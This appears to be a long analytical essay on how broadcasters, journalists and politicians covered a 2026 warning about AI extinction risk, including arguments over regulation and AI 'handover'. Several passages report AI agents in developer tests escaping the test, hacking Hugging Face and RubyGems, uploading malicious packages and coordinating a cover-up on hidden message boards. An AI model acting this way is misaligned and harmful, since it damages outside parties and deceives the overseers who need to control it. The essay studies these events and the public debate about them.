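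The table compares these interviews with the other main broadcasts. "Yes" means the programme covered the subject, however briefly, and a question mark means coverage is unconfirmed. Only the PBS row is based on a full transcript. The other rows are based on descriptions and reviews, which can show that a subject came up but not that it was left out.

| Programme | Claim | Probability | Mechanism | Evidence | Dissent | Remedy |
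|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PBS News Hour*, Bennett and Ramkumar, 9 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about motives | Yes |
| CNN, Cooper and Coxon, 9 September | Yes | ? | In part | ? | Yes, about motives | Yes |
| Fox News, Baier and Coxon, 10 September (podcast version) | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
| *The Megyn Kelly Show*, Kelly and Coxon, 10 September | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes, about motives | Yes |
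| ABC evening news, 14 September | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| NBC evening news, 14 September | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| CBS evening news, 14 September | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Probably | ? |
| NPR, Geoff Brumfiel's explainer | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| CBS *Sunday Morning*, David Pogue's report, 27 September | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

The three evening newscasts have the most question marks, so the table cannot prove that short reports leave out more than long ones. The word counts are better evidence for that. The "Probably" for CBS reflects Bonilla's opinion that CBS let viewers decide for themselves while ABC and NBC echoed "hysterical fears." Tim Graham (2026) also complained about the coverage in *BROADCAST BIAS*, on Fox News' opinion pages. He accused the networks of embracing a new form of panic and compared it to their coverage of global warming. The two judgements are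 not independent, because Graham has long been an editor at NewsBusters, the site Bonilla writes for.

Pogue's report had the best guests of any programme in the table. CBS News lists Daniel Kokotajlo, Geoffrey Hinton and Alex Turner on the dangers of AI, and Andrew Ng on whether to take those dangers seriously. This three-to-one split may fairly reflect whom the news was about, but it is a poor guide to how AI researchers divide. Five people, including Pogue, also had to share the report's running time. A newsmagazine can include a dissenter, but the more guests it has, the closer each of them comes to speaking in sound bites.

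### What a "yes" can hide

Even the PBS segment covered some of the six parts thinly. Ramkumar explained recursive self-improvement clearly, then said the resulting systems might learn "how to reject human commands", take charge of drones or robots and decide that their objectives did not require humans. This covers the first and last steps of the argument for loss of control but omits the middle one, which is why a system that people had trained to obey them would learn to refuse. Hinton's airport example or the experiment with the misplaced coin would have explained this in about half a minute, and the segment had time for either.

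The probability and its attribution changed as speakers repeated it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had given a personal estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. Ramkumar quoted a top scientist at the company as saying "we think" the chance was more than 10 percent, which makes it sound like Anthropic's official estimate. Soon afterwards Bennett attributed "a roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon. None of this is a serious distortion, and live speech is always imprecise, but it would have misled viewers about whose estimate it was.

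Bennett did handle another likely misunderstanding very well. He asked whether people who give such numbers mean a future system much more capable than today's, rather than a chatbot that is out to kill everybody, and Ramkumar agreed. Coxon made a similar distinction on CNN. According to TMZ, he told Cooper that today's AI does not threaten civilisation, but that he is frightened by how fast it is improving itself. TMZ joked that readers could "breathe a bit easier" because extinction was not imminent.

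That qualification also answers part of a complaint from the other side. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spending weeks wrongly telling people that software was now as aware as a human and about to wipe them all out. Some reports may have given that impression, but PBS viewers heard nearly the reverse, and awareness was not part of the argument as Hinton or Ramkumar explained it. Bode is more convincing in saying that the hurried adoption of unreliable AI could kill people in other ways, and that the news that month was not about this.

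Very short items can also fail by placing facts side by side without connecting them. The description of a video from that week, ABC News' *Experts sound alarm about AI's growing power* (2026), has two sentences. The first is about AI solving a complex problem about the movement of water and air in 88 hours, and the second is about a researcher at Anthropic quitting over fears about AI. They are connected because the mathematical result is evidence for the first step of the argument, that AI will become more capable than people. But a viewer who doesn't know the other two steps can conclude only that AI is very capable and that someone is afraid of it.

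### Doubts about motives

In all three interviews where the hosts' challenge to the warning is known, they questioned the speakers' motives. Bennett raised the suspicion that executives and researchers sound alarms to serve their own interests. Ramkumar replied that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Cooper asked Coxon whether the companies' calls for regulation were just "lip service", and Coxon said the companies were "begging to be regulated." Kelly asked Coxon about a possible political motive and a connection to Bernie Sanders's bill.

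These were reasonable questions that viewers would have had too, and a political journalist knows how to ask them about anyone. But they can establish only whether Coxon means what he says. He could be sincere and still be wrong about superintelligence, and Anthropic could profit from a warning that is true. To test the warning itself, an interviewer has to ask whether AI can really improve itself without limit, or why training would fail to give it the goals its makers want.

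The following week, Max Zahn put the scenario to such a test in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) by asking outside analysts about it. Peter Slattery of MIT gave it some credence but said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the cycle of self-improvement is feasible. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University said the hype about existential risk was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening." Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology thought people were right to feel that the industry was doing something dangerous.

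Zahn also gave the evidence in more detail than PBS did. He put the number of OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack at about 700. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar attacks, although those models had access to the internet from the start. In every case, the developers had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do. This is a reason to be somewhat less alarmed about products on sale today, but it isn't much reassurance about what the models would do without safeguards.

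Print articles have more room, but readers may not finish them. Das, the first outright sceptic Zahn names, appears after about 700 words, which would take more than four and a half minutes to read aloud, so readers who stop early will miss him. Despite its extra length, the article also wrongly calls Coxon a safety researcher.

Several programmes interviewed other journalists rather than people from the laboratories. Bennett's guest was a reporter. On 9 September CNN's Boris Sanchez and Brianna Keilar talked to the technology journalist Jacob Ward, who mentioned bioweapons. A week later the public radio programme *On the Media* gave its first 20 minutes to Joshua Rothman, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*. According to WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, he and Brooke Gladstone discussed how a narrative that maximises AI's power and one that minimises it can both lead people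 to misunderstand AI.

A good reporter is often the better choice for a short segment. Ramkumar could summarise Coxon's argument and Sacks's objection in consecutive answers, and he had no stake in either. But a host cannot cross-examine a reporter about other people's beliefs. If Bennett had asked why a machine would reject commands, Ramkumar could only have passed on what researchers had told him.

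### The complaint that Coxon gave no specifics

Two days after Coxon's post, the technology reporter Emily Forlini published the most detailed criticism of his message, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Forlini (2026) wrote that the message was vague, offered no proof and gave the public nothing to act on. A friend of hers, an arts reporter, had asked what to do about the impending apocalypse, and Forlini could not find an answer in the thread. She also quoted two other journalists. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that the result would be "terrible policy." Ian Krietzberg of Puck said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices.

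These complaints are about three different things that were missing, each for a different reason. One is proof of wrongdoing. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails or an example of executives ignoring a warning. Krietzberg is right that Coxon produced nothing of the kind. More airtime would not have changed that, because Coxon said he had seen no corner-cutting at Anthropic. His accusation was that the race itself is reckless, even if every company in it follows its own rules. Documents would do little to prove this, since the companies say openly that they are racing. The word "whistleblower" in Kelly's headline implies a kind of evidence that Coxon never claimed to have.

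Another is a concrete account of how AI could kill people. Coxon is partly to blame here, because the thread says that superintelligent systems could soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", but not how this would lead to deaths. When the columnist Neil Steinberg asked Google's chatbot how it could happen, it kept answering in abstractions. But a scenario can fit in one sentence, as when Jackson told ABC that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face. This is far short of extinction, but it is easy to picture and starts from something that has already happened.

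The last is a remedy, and Forlini is partly mistaken about it. She wrote that Coxon did not suggest any new legislation, but *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* reports that he raised the possibility of a temporary ban on further advances in AI's capabilities if companies and governments could not agree to slow down. Ramkumar told PBS viewers that Coxon and those who agree with him want the United States, China and other leading economies to coordinate a slowdown, and added that this seemed unlikely to happen. These proposals are drastic but lack detail, such as who would enforce the ban and how anyone would measure capability.

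Forlini's friend would still not have known what to do, because an arts reporter cannot bring about a ban or a treaty. Coxon appealed most directly to other researchers, asking them to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without understanding its mind. That advice is specific, but it applies to perhaps a few thousand people. When the post reached a general audience, no one had written an equivalent appeal for everybody else. Other X users supplied one, telling people to call their legislators. Hinton had asked the public to do the same in 2025, but CBS cut the request from its edited report, so even a speaker who tells people what to do cannot count on the audience hearing it.

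Vague alarm can have odd effects. One of Steinberg's neighbours in a Chicago suburb told him how worried she was, and another was storing freeze-dried food, which would be little help against a hostile superintelligence. This is an anecdote about two people in a humorous column, but it fits Forlini's concern that people who get a threat without a remedy will feel anxious and then improvise.

Forlini was fairer to Coxon than the critics she quoted were. She valued that he had given up his Anthropic shares, and thought his lack of detail might help because other researchers could speak up without feeling they had to prove anything. She seems right, since his colleagues' replies on X were among the most informative things published that week, though they contained no documents either. Most of those colleagues would have stayed silent if they had needed proof of misconduct.

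Hugh Linehan criticized journalists instead. His column for *The Irish Times*, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), ran under the complaint that media coverage of the debate leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers." Some of that shortage isn't the media's fault, because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and Slattery could not have removed the uncertainty about self-improvement by talking for longer. A report can still tell the audience that a question is open and who disagrees about it.

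Other answers did exist, and programmes had time to give them. The PBS segment had nearly 900 words left after covering all six parts, so its explanation lacked a step because Bennett did not ask about it, not because time ran out. In a two-minute report, time is the problem, and Coxon could not have solved it by preparing better because he did not control the report. He did control his thread, which had no time limit, and a single post there saying what an ordinary reader could do would have answered Forlini's friend.

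### What an hour adds

Lack of time is no excuse in a long interview. Kelly's show runs for two hours each weekday on satellite radio. According to her summary, she and Coxon discussed why he believes AI threatens humanity, why the danger is growing, how it could wipe people out and what anyone can do about it. Even half an hour on these subjects would allow about 4,500 words. An account with all six parts, at PBS's level of detail, would take about 500 words, so a host would have time to return to the mechanism several times.

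The extra time also lets a guest answer accusations that would otherwise linger. Kelly could ask about Sanders's bill and then follow up on the answer. In a short live segment, a question about hidden political motives takes up much of the interview, and the audience may remember the suspicion better than the reply.

How much the time helps depends on how the host uses it. In October Jon Stewart interviewed Coxon, and the headline of *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (Previty, 2026) described Stewart as "stunned." *Jacob Ward Stuns CNN Anchors with Blunt AI Warning* (Leeman, 2026) had treated Ward's earlier CNN segment in much the same way. A host's shock makes a good headline, so articles like these probably exaggerate it, and a stunned host can still ask hard questions. But if other outlets mainly pick up the shock, a host has little incentive to spend ten minutes on whether AI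 self-improvement would hit a limit.

Most long interviews also have only one guest. On 8 October, a day after Previty's article, the magazine *Quillette* published *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview it lists as a 34-minute read. Lehmann asked Kaplan why he thinks the people who warn of doom are wrong, what the incidents with rogue agents did and did not show, and where the real risks lie. Someone who heard Coxon and then read Kaplan would have learned more about the subject than any newscast could teach. Few people probably did both, because *Quillette* and Stewart attract very different audiences.

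A long programme can include both sides. The science magazine Undark started a podcast for this purpose in 2024, and its *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought together Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who disagrees with him. The hosts, Brooke Borel and Anna Rothschild, wanted to find common ground and points that people overlook when they argue online, not to stage a debate or force an agreement. This is harder to produce than an interview with one guest, because it needs two experts who are willing to listen to each other and hosts who know the subject well enough to notice when the guests are talking past each other. It also lacks the appeal of a single person with a dramatic story.

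### Who is listening

Short reports still reach far more people at once. By Nielsen's ratings, the evening newscasts of ABC, NBC and CBS together averaged roughly 18 million viewers in the 2024–25 season, down from more than 50 million in 1980. Baier's programme on Fox drew around three million in 2025. Kelly had more than three million YouTube subscribers that year, but this number is not comparable because it does not measure how many people watched a particular interview. Many subscribers will have skipped the one with Coxon, while others will have heard it on the radio or as a podcast.

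A long interview can reach a large audience. Donald Trump's October 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan lasted about three hours and passed 30 million views on YouTube within days. But that count includes people who stopped watching early, and very few guests are candidates for president. An AI researcher normally reaches a much larger audience on a newscast than in a long interview.

Attention can also be measured by the total time people spend watching or listening. Suppose that 18 million people watch a two-minute report and one million listen to an hour-long interview. The report gets 36 million minutes of attention and the interview gets 60 million, but the interview reaches 17 million fewer people. The report is better for making the public aware that a risk exists, while the interview is better for helping some people understand the risk well enough to argue about it.

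The audiences also differ in how interested they already are in AI, which ratings do not show. People who watch the evening news usually want to know what happened that day, and they see the AI story among the other news. Someone who starts an hour-long interview with Coxon has already decided that the subject is interesting. So the longest explanations tend to reach people who were already curious, while people who have never thought about the subject, and most need an explanation, get the shortest ones. Kelly's interview may be a partial exception, since many of her listeners follow her for politics and would not have gone looking for an AI researcher.

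Many people encounter a long interview only through excerpts. Kelly's programme picked out two parts for its website, one on how AI could wipe out humanity and one on Coxon's alleged political motives. TMZ took two clips from his conversation with Cooper, one of them about how he had not meant to go viral.

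## How political commentators of left and right responded

On 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders and then Steve Bannon spoke from the same stage in Washington. Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie," not a progressive or conservative issue. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for more than a decade, organised the event. Axios had reported the day before that Coxon would take part.

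The people who dismissed the warning also came from both left and right. On 14 September David Futrelle told readers of *The Nation*, a magazine of the American left, to be afraid, while Natasha Lennard argued in *The Intercept*, also on the left, that the fear was a distraction. On the right, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck had signed calls to ban superintelligence, while writers at NewsBusters and the Daily Wire suspected a scheme to win favourable regulation. Only a count of articles could show which way each side's outlets leaned overall.

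### Shared remedies, different fears

In Washington, Sanders and Bannon both warned of catastrophe and attacked the power of AI billionaires. But they disagreed about China, which Sanders sees as a partner in any solution and Bannon sees as a thief. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and AI technology first and regulate AI at home afterwards. A government could pursue both policies, as the United States did when it signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while refusing to sell it advanced technology.

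Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about who should act. Sanders favours legislation, while Bannon prefers an executive order or something like it from Trump, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). Bannon argued that a law would take too long because both the technology and "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside" are complicated. Both plans needed Trump's help, but he had just rejected calls for more oversight.

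The Future of Life Institute had already won endorsements from both camps in March for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the institute's head of communications, Ben Cumming, named Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as people "fighting for the same thing." The newspaper describes all four as endorsers, but the well-known names that open the declaration's list include Bannon, Beck and Nader and not Sanders. Progressive Democrats of America, a group that has long supported Sanders, did endorse it.

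The declaration has 34 principles under five themes, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. One would prohibit developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and control it. Others would require off-switches and forbid systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. But most of the text is about other subjects, such as monopolies, privacy, work, family, faith and chatbots that make children emotionally dependent, and none of the principles mentions extinction.

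That breadth helps explain why the declaration attracted the American Federation of Teachers, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. A teacher might endorse it because of chatbots in children's lives, and a pastor because it defends families and congregations. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that the new allies "don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears." The endorsements are good evidence that many kinds of people want AI companies restrained, but they provide little evidence of how many endorsers expect a catastrophe.

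Beck and Bannon had also signed an earlier statement from the institute, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Reuters describes it as a call for a ban on superintelligence until the public demands the technology and science finds a safe way forward. Beck's signature on this statement is better evidence that he takes superintelligence seriously than his signature on the declaration, because the ban was the statement's only demand. But it doesn't show whether he expects extinction or objects to building superintelligence on religious or political grounds.

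*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) compared the summer's hacking incidents to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one probably has an infestation. Besides the attack on Hugging Face and the five that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, OpenAI had admitted that its agents hacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a code repository that software developers rely on. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems attack said that the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign."

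Futrelle relied most on a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack by independent researchers OpenAI had invited to investigate. It describes about 1,200 agents (ABC reported about 700) that planned the attack, and then a cover-up, on secret message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Futrelle acknowledged that the agents were not superhumanly intelligent, but he was alarmed that they were persistent, well coordinated and unconstrained by ethics. He wanted aggressive regulation.

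Sanders's allies agreed that AI companies were out of control but proposed different remedies. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, co-sponsored Sanders's ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed a federal agency, certification that a model is safely contained before its release, mandatory insurance, criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models, and hearings with protection for whistleblowers. Pramila Jayapal wanted to shut down dangerous models and remove the executives who approved them. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, asked for a pause, which might prevent an AI takeover. According to The Daily Wire, he also asked for AI profits to be redistributed, which addresses a different problem.

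Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* supports strong restrictions on AI while remaining undecided about extinction. It argues that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it ends the species, and that "ruthless private companies" should not have so much power over the future.

### The argument that the warnings are advertising

Karl Bode, who had accused the press of lazy journalism, also thinks the industry benefits from its own doomsday talk. AI companies make money when investors and customers believe their software is extraordinarily powerful, and warning that it could kill everyone makes it sound that way. Bode sees no evidence for the warning, so he concludes that people hear it so often because it helps the industry.

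Other writers on the left agreed. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is of the utmost importance and deserves unprecedented investment. Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) described a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic.

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), Bode accepts that people could use AI agents to develop bioweapons or dismantle an energy grid. He also thinks researchers' alarm about automated hacking is "broadly authentic." He shares much of Dario Amodei's fear of misuse but rejects the claim that AI could escape human control.

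The summer's incidents bear on that claim. Bode wrote that the researchers had panicked because their company's hacking software did what people had programmed it to do. He is right that OpenAI was running a test and wanted to see what the agents could do. But OpenAI had not asked the agents to leave the test, attack another company or conceal the evidence, so the investigators' report is evidence of a small, temporary loss of control. Bode is also right that nobody has shown that AI could kill everyone, but it is no longer accurate to say that there is "no evidence" to support the worry.

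The financial part of the argument is harder to check. If the warnings were good advertising, one might expect AI companies' shares to rise after them. Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell during the week of Coxon's resignation in September. Anthropic still went public on 19 November (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI*, 2026), but six days later its shares were trading below their first-day price (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, so none of this refutes Seymour. He could answer that talking about extinction did little harm to a company that was still able to go public. But he needs evidence that the warnings helped, and the September fall is slight evidence against this.

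The argument also works only if the people giving the warnings have something to sell, as Amodei and Sam Altman do. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares but, as The Daily Wire suspected, still held some in OpenAI. Those shares could rise if his post made AI in general look more valuable, but they would probably fall if governments adopted the ban he suggested, so including the ban was a poor way to push up their price.

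Some people who give the warning have no products to sell. Bengio and Stuart Russell are professors, and Hinton had left Google more than three years earlier. The science writer Philip Ball made a related complaint about insiders in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), saying that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. His first point is fair for some predictions about society. Hinton has admitted, for example, that he misjudged the future of radiologists partly because he didn't really understand their job. But he was close to right about how well machines would read scans, and the warning is mainly about the abilities of future systems. Ball's second point does not apply to researchers outside the industry who reach the same conclusion.

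### The argument that the warnings serve regulatory capture

Jorge Bonilla of NewsBusters accused the "Elitist Media" of campaigning for regulatory capture, which would let the AI industry control its own rules. He based this accusation on the tone of two newscasts, but he preferred CBS's coverage, which suggests the networks were not acting together.

The Daily Wire, a conservative site, made a much more detailed argument. It asked why a company preparing to sell shares would let people say on national television that its product might eliminate humanity. On its theory, Coxon's resignation was "an op" to help Anthropic, which was falling behind OpenAI but had a reputation for caring about safety. If the public became frightened enough to demand regulation, politicians would turn to Anthropic for help with the rules, which would then shut out its competitors, especially makers of open-source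 models.

The premise that Anthropic was losing rested on a newspaper report of OpenAI's own claims for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. By November, Mills (2026) was writing of Anthropic's "lead at the frontier" in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. This weakens the argument only slightly, because a company can want favourable rules whether it is ahead or behind.

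The warning did lead politicians to demand regulation. The Daily Wire cited a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who responded to Coxon's post this way, all but three of them Democrats. Those 19 Democrats are a small fraction of the party's governors and members of Congress, so the article greatly exaggerated in claiming that "pretty much the entire Democratic Party" lined up. Three Republicans, including Ted Cruz, also called for regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that Democrats promote the warning in order to control the industry.

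Whether regulation would protect the largest companies depends on the regulation. Khanna's certificates and compulsory insurance could do so, because large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and premiums that start-ups cannot. A ban on superintelligence would restrict the companies closest to building it, although it could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. Liability for developers, which the declaration includes, would cost the largest companies most if their models did the most damage. The declaration also includes a principle against regulatory capture, that AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them", though this would be hard to enforce.

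Political spending is another way to test the claim that AI regulation protects large companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, are trying to minimise restrictions on AI with backing from Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump. The super PACs accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. So at least two very large companies have backed campaigns against regulation that supposedly protects companies like them, though the accusation could still be true of Anthropic alone. Although OpenAI backs these campaigns, it has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules.

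The remaining premise is that somebody coordinated Coxon's post for Anthropic's benefit. The Daily Wire relied here on the researcher Parker Thayer, who noticed that the first three people to share the post with comments worked for groups funded largely or partly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. On the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn gave more than $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project, $516,000 to Encode and $2 million to a sister organisation of the AI Policy Network.

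The grants are documented, but they don't support the article's conclusion. Tallinn was, according to Reuters, an early supporter of the Future of Life Institute, which was founded in 2014, seven years before Anthropic. He was evidently funding warnings about AI long before he could have done so for Anthropic's benefit. People who work on AI policy are also the most likely to notice a *Wall Street Journal* story about it within 15 minutes. The article's other evidence is a photograph of Coxon on the website of Newspeak, a British organisation that, according to the article, runs influence campaigns. Even if Coxon was once a political operative, that would not show that Anthropic "deployed" him, and he told Bret Baier that he had not coordinated his resignation with any third party. Megyn Kelly had raised a similar suspicion about his politics.

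The shared donors are still a reasonable concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of them risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. The Future of Life Institute has also funded 30 projects to produce videos and other material about AI safety, and its website advertises a budget of $100,000 a month. This is ordinary advocacy that the institute discloses, not a secret operation by Anthropic, but viewers of a sponsored video should know who paid for it.

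The Daily Wire is suspicious, but its position is closer to Coxon's than its account of him suggests. It considers the prediction that AI will kill everyone within a few years ridiculous, partly because no one has explained how it would happen, and partly because companies don't want to end the civilisation in which they make money. The warning is about an accident, though, so what the companies want is only weak evidence against it. But The Daily Wire also calls misalignment, in which AI develops goals that conflict with human interests, "the core risk of artificial intelligence", and says this is not a James Cameron fantasy. It wants people it can trust, "so not Democrats", to put controls in place, and complains that many conservatives want to do nothing. It distrusts the people giving the warning and the politicians repeating it more than it doubts that AI could be dangerous.

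### The argument that the warnings are a distraction

Lennard declined to guess whether Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk believed what they said, and her argument does not depend on it. She argued that AI already does known harm through data centres, weapons and the enrichment of a few executives. Focusing on a hypothetical apocalypse draws attention away from that harm, which benefits the executives responsible for it. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" of not addressing the harm. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) similarly argued that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

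This argument is more careful than the one about advertising, because a true warning can also be a distraction. Neither side disputes that data centres and military AI exist, so the argument depends on whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from them. Experimenters have tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms, and the best-known experiment found no such effect on individual readers. But Lennard's worry applies at least as much to legislators and editors, who have a limited number of hearings and front pages.

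The proposals of September 2026 give Lennard some support. Khanna's five measures all concern containing, certifying or overseeing powerful AI, and none addresses data centres or AI in war, the two harms in her subtitle. The declaration is broader, with principles on jobs, children, privacy and monopoly alongside the ban on superintelligence. One of its endorsers is Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, whose podcast discussion of the "AI hype machine" Lennard linked to in her article. Whittaker evidently thought she could criticise the hype and still sign the declaration. Even so, the declaration has no principle about data centres, and the only weapons it mentions are weapons of mass destruction.

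Lennard also found the timing suspicious, since the executives spoke just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the warnings were not new, which weakens the case that they were meant to change the subject. Many of the same people had signed the extinction statement in 2023, as she noted herself, and the hacking incidents explain the timing at least as well. If there was a plan to change the subject, it also seems to have failed. In late November, Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, still found substantial public concern about data centres in recent polls. Anger about data centres may even have helped Coxon's warning spread, in which case the two worries reinforce each other.

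Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy endorsed the declaration, makes a version of the complaint that could be true even if everyone who warns about extinction is sincere and right. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to opposing camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to push back against. Meanwhile, she said, the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention than they get.

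### Whether people should ever hand power to AI

In November 2026, commentators began asking whether people should ever willingly give AI power. Until then, they had mostly asked whether AI might take it. On November 25, Mills reported a consensus among some of Anthropic's staff that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, an idea called "handover."

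Supporters of letting AI make decisions argue that if AI proved better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, insisting on human decisions would mean accepting deaths that AI would have prevented. They consider that irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) recounts how the blogger Scott Alexander took the idea to its limit. Alexander wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, a condition that would be hard to meet, we should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit.

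Others accept handover reluctantly. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the writer Ruxandra Teslo's conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that such rule was "still much better" than everyone dying.

Opponents value self-government for its own sake. They can agree that an AI would make better decisions and still object, as people object to a wise dictator. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, so the comparison with cars does not address their objection. Teslo complains that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for that choice. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, put the objection in religious terms when he told Axios that God gave dominion over the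 Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future."

Amodei replied on X the same day. According to Castro, he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." He said he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products." Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

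He had a fair complaint about the headline. Axios wrote that AI leaders were clashing over "surrendering human free will", but the article's first sentence says only that some at Anthropic would surrender "some decision-making power." Critics argued that one would lead to the other, but the headline made surrendering free will sound like Anthropic's proposal. Most of the remarks that Mills collected also fit Amodei's distinction. He had said that AI should take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that AI systems might one day lead scientific projects and give human researchers their orders. Both are tasks, even if the second is an uncomfortable one. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

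One of Amodei's earlier remarks fits less well with his denial. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, and added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values. But deciding who gets what is much of what governments do, so it is hard to call it a task like driving. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his previous remarks. An old Anthropic presentation slide, made public during a lawsuit, is also awkward for the company because it described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

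Several independent writers were unconvinced by Amodei's denial. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected to the claim about democracy, writing in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that nobody voted for a project to replace people with machines, or would if they had the chance. His objection applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies are also trying to build superintelligence.

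It is unclear how many people in AI favour handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people "don't always think it's good." Much of the coverage conflated the belief that handover will happen with the belief that it should. The man Teslo spoke to expected handover but was not very enthusiastic about it.

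On 4 December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the companies rejecting handover have nothing better to offer. He wrote that every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. That last option is close to what Sanders, Bannon and Beck had asked for, though their ban would end if scientists and the public were satisfied.

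The declaration that Bannon and Beck endorsed allows some kinds of handover. It says that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which would let a majority delegate a great deal. But it also says that AI must not irreversibly limit human agency, so people would have to be able to take the power back. Hinton had been trying since 2023 to explain on television the question of whether anyone could take power back from a superintelligence that tried to keep it.

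## What counts of news coverage show

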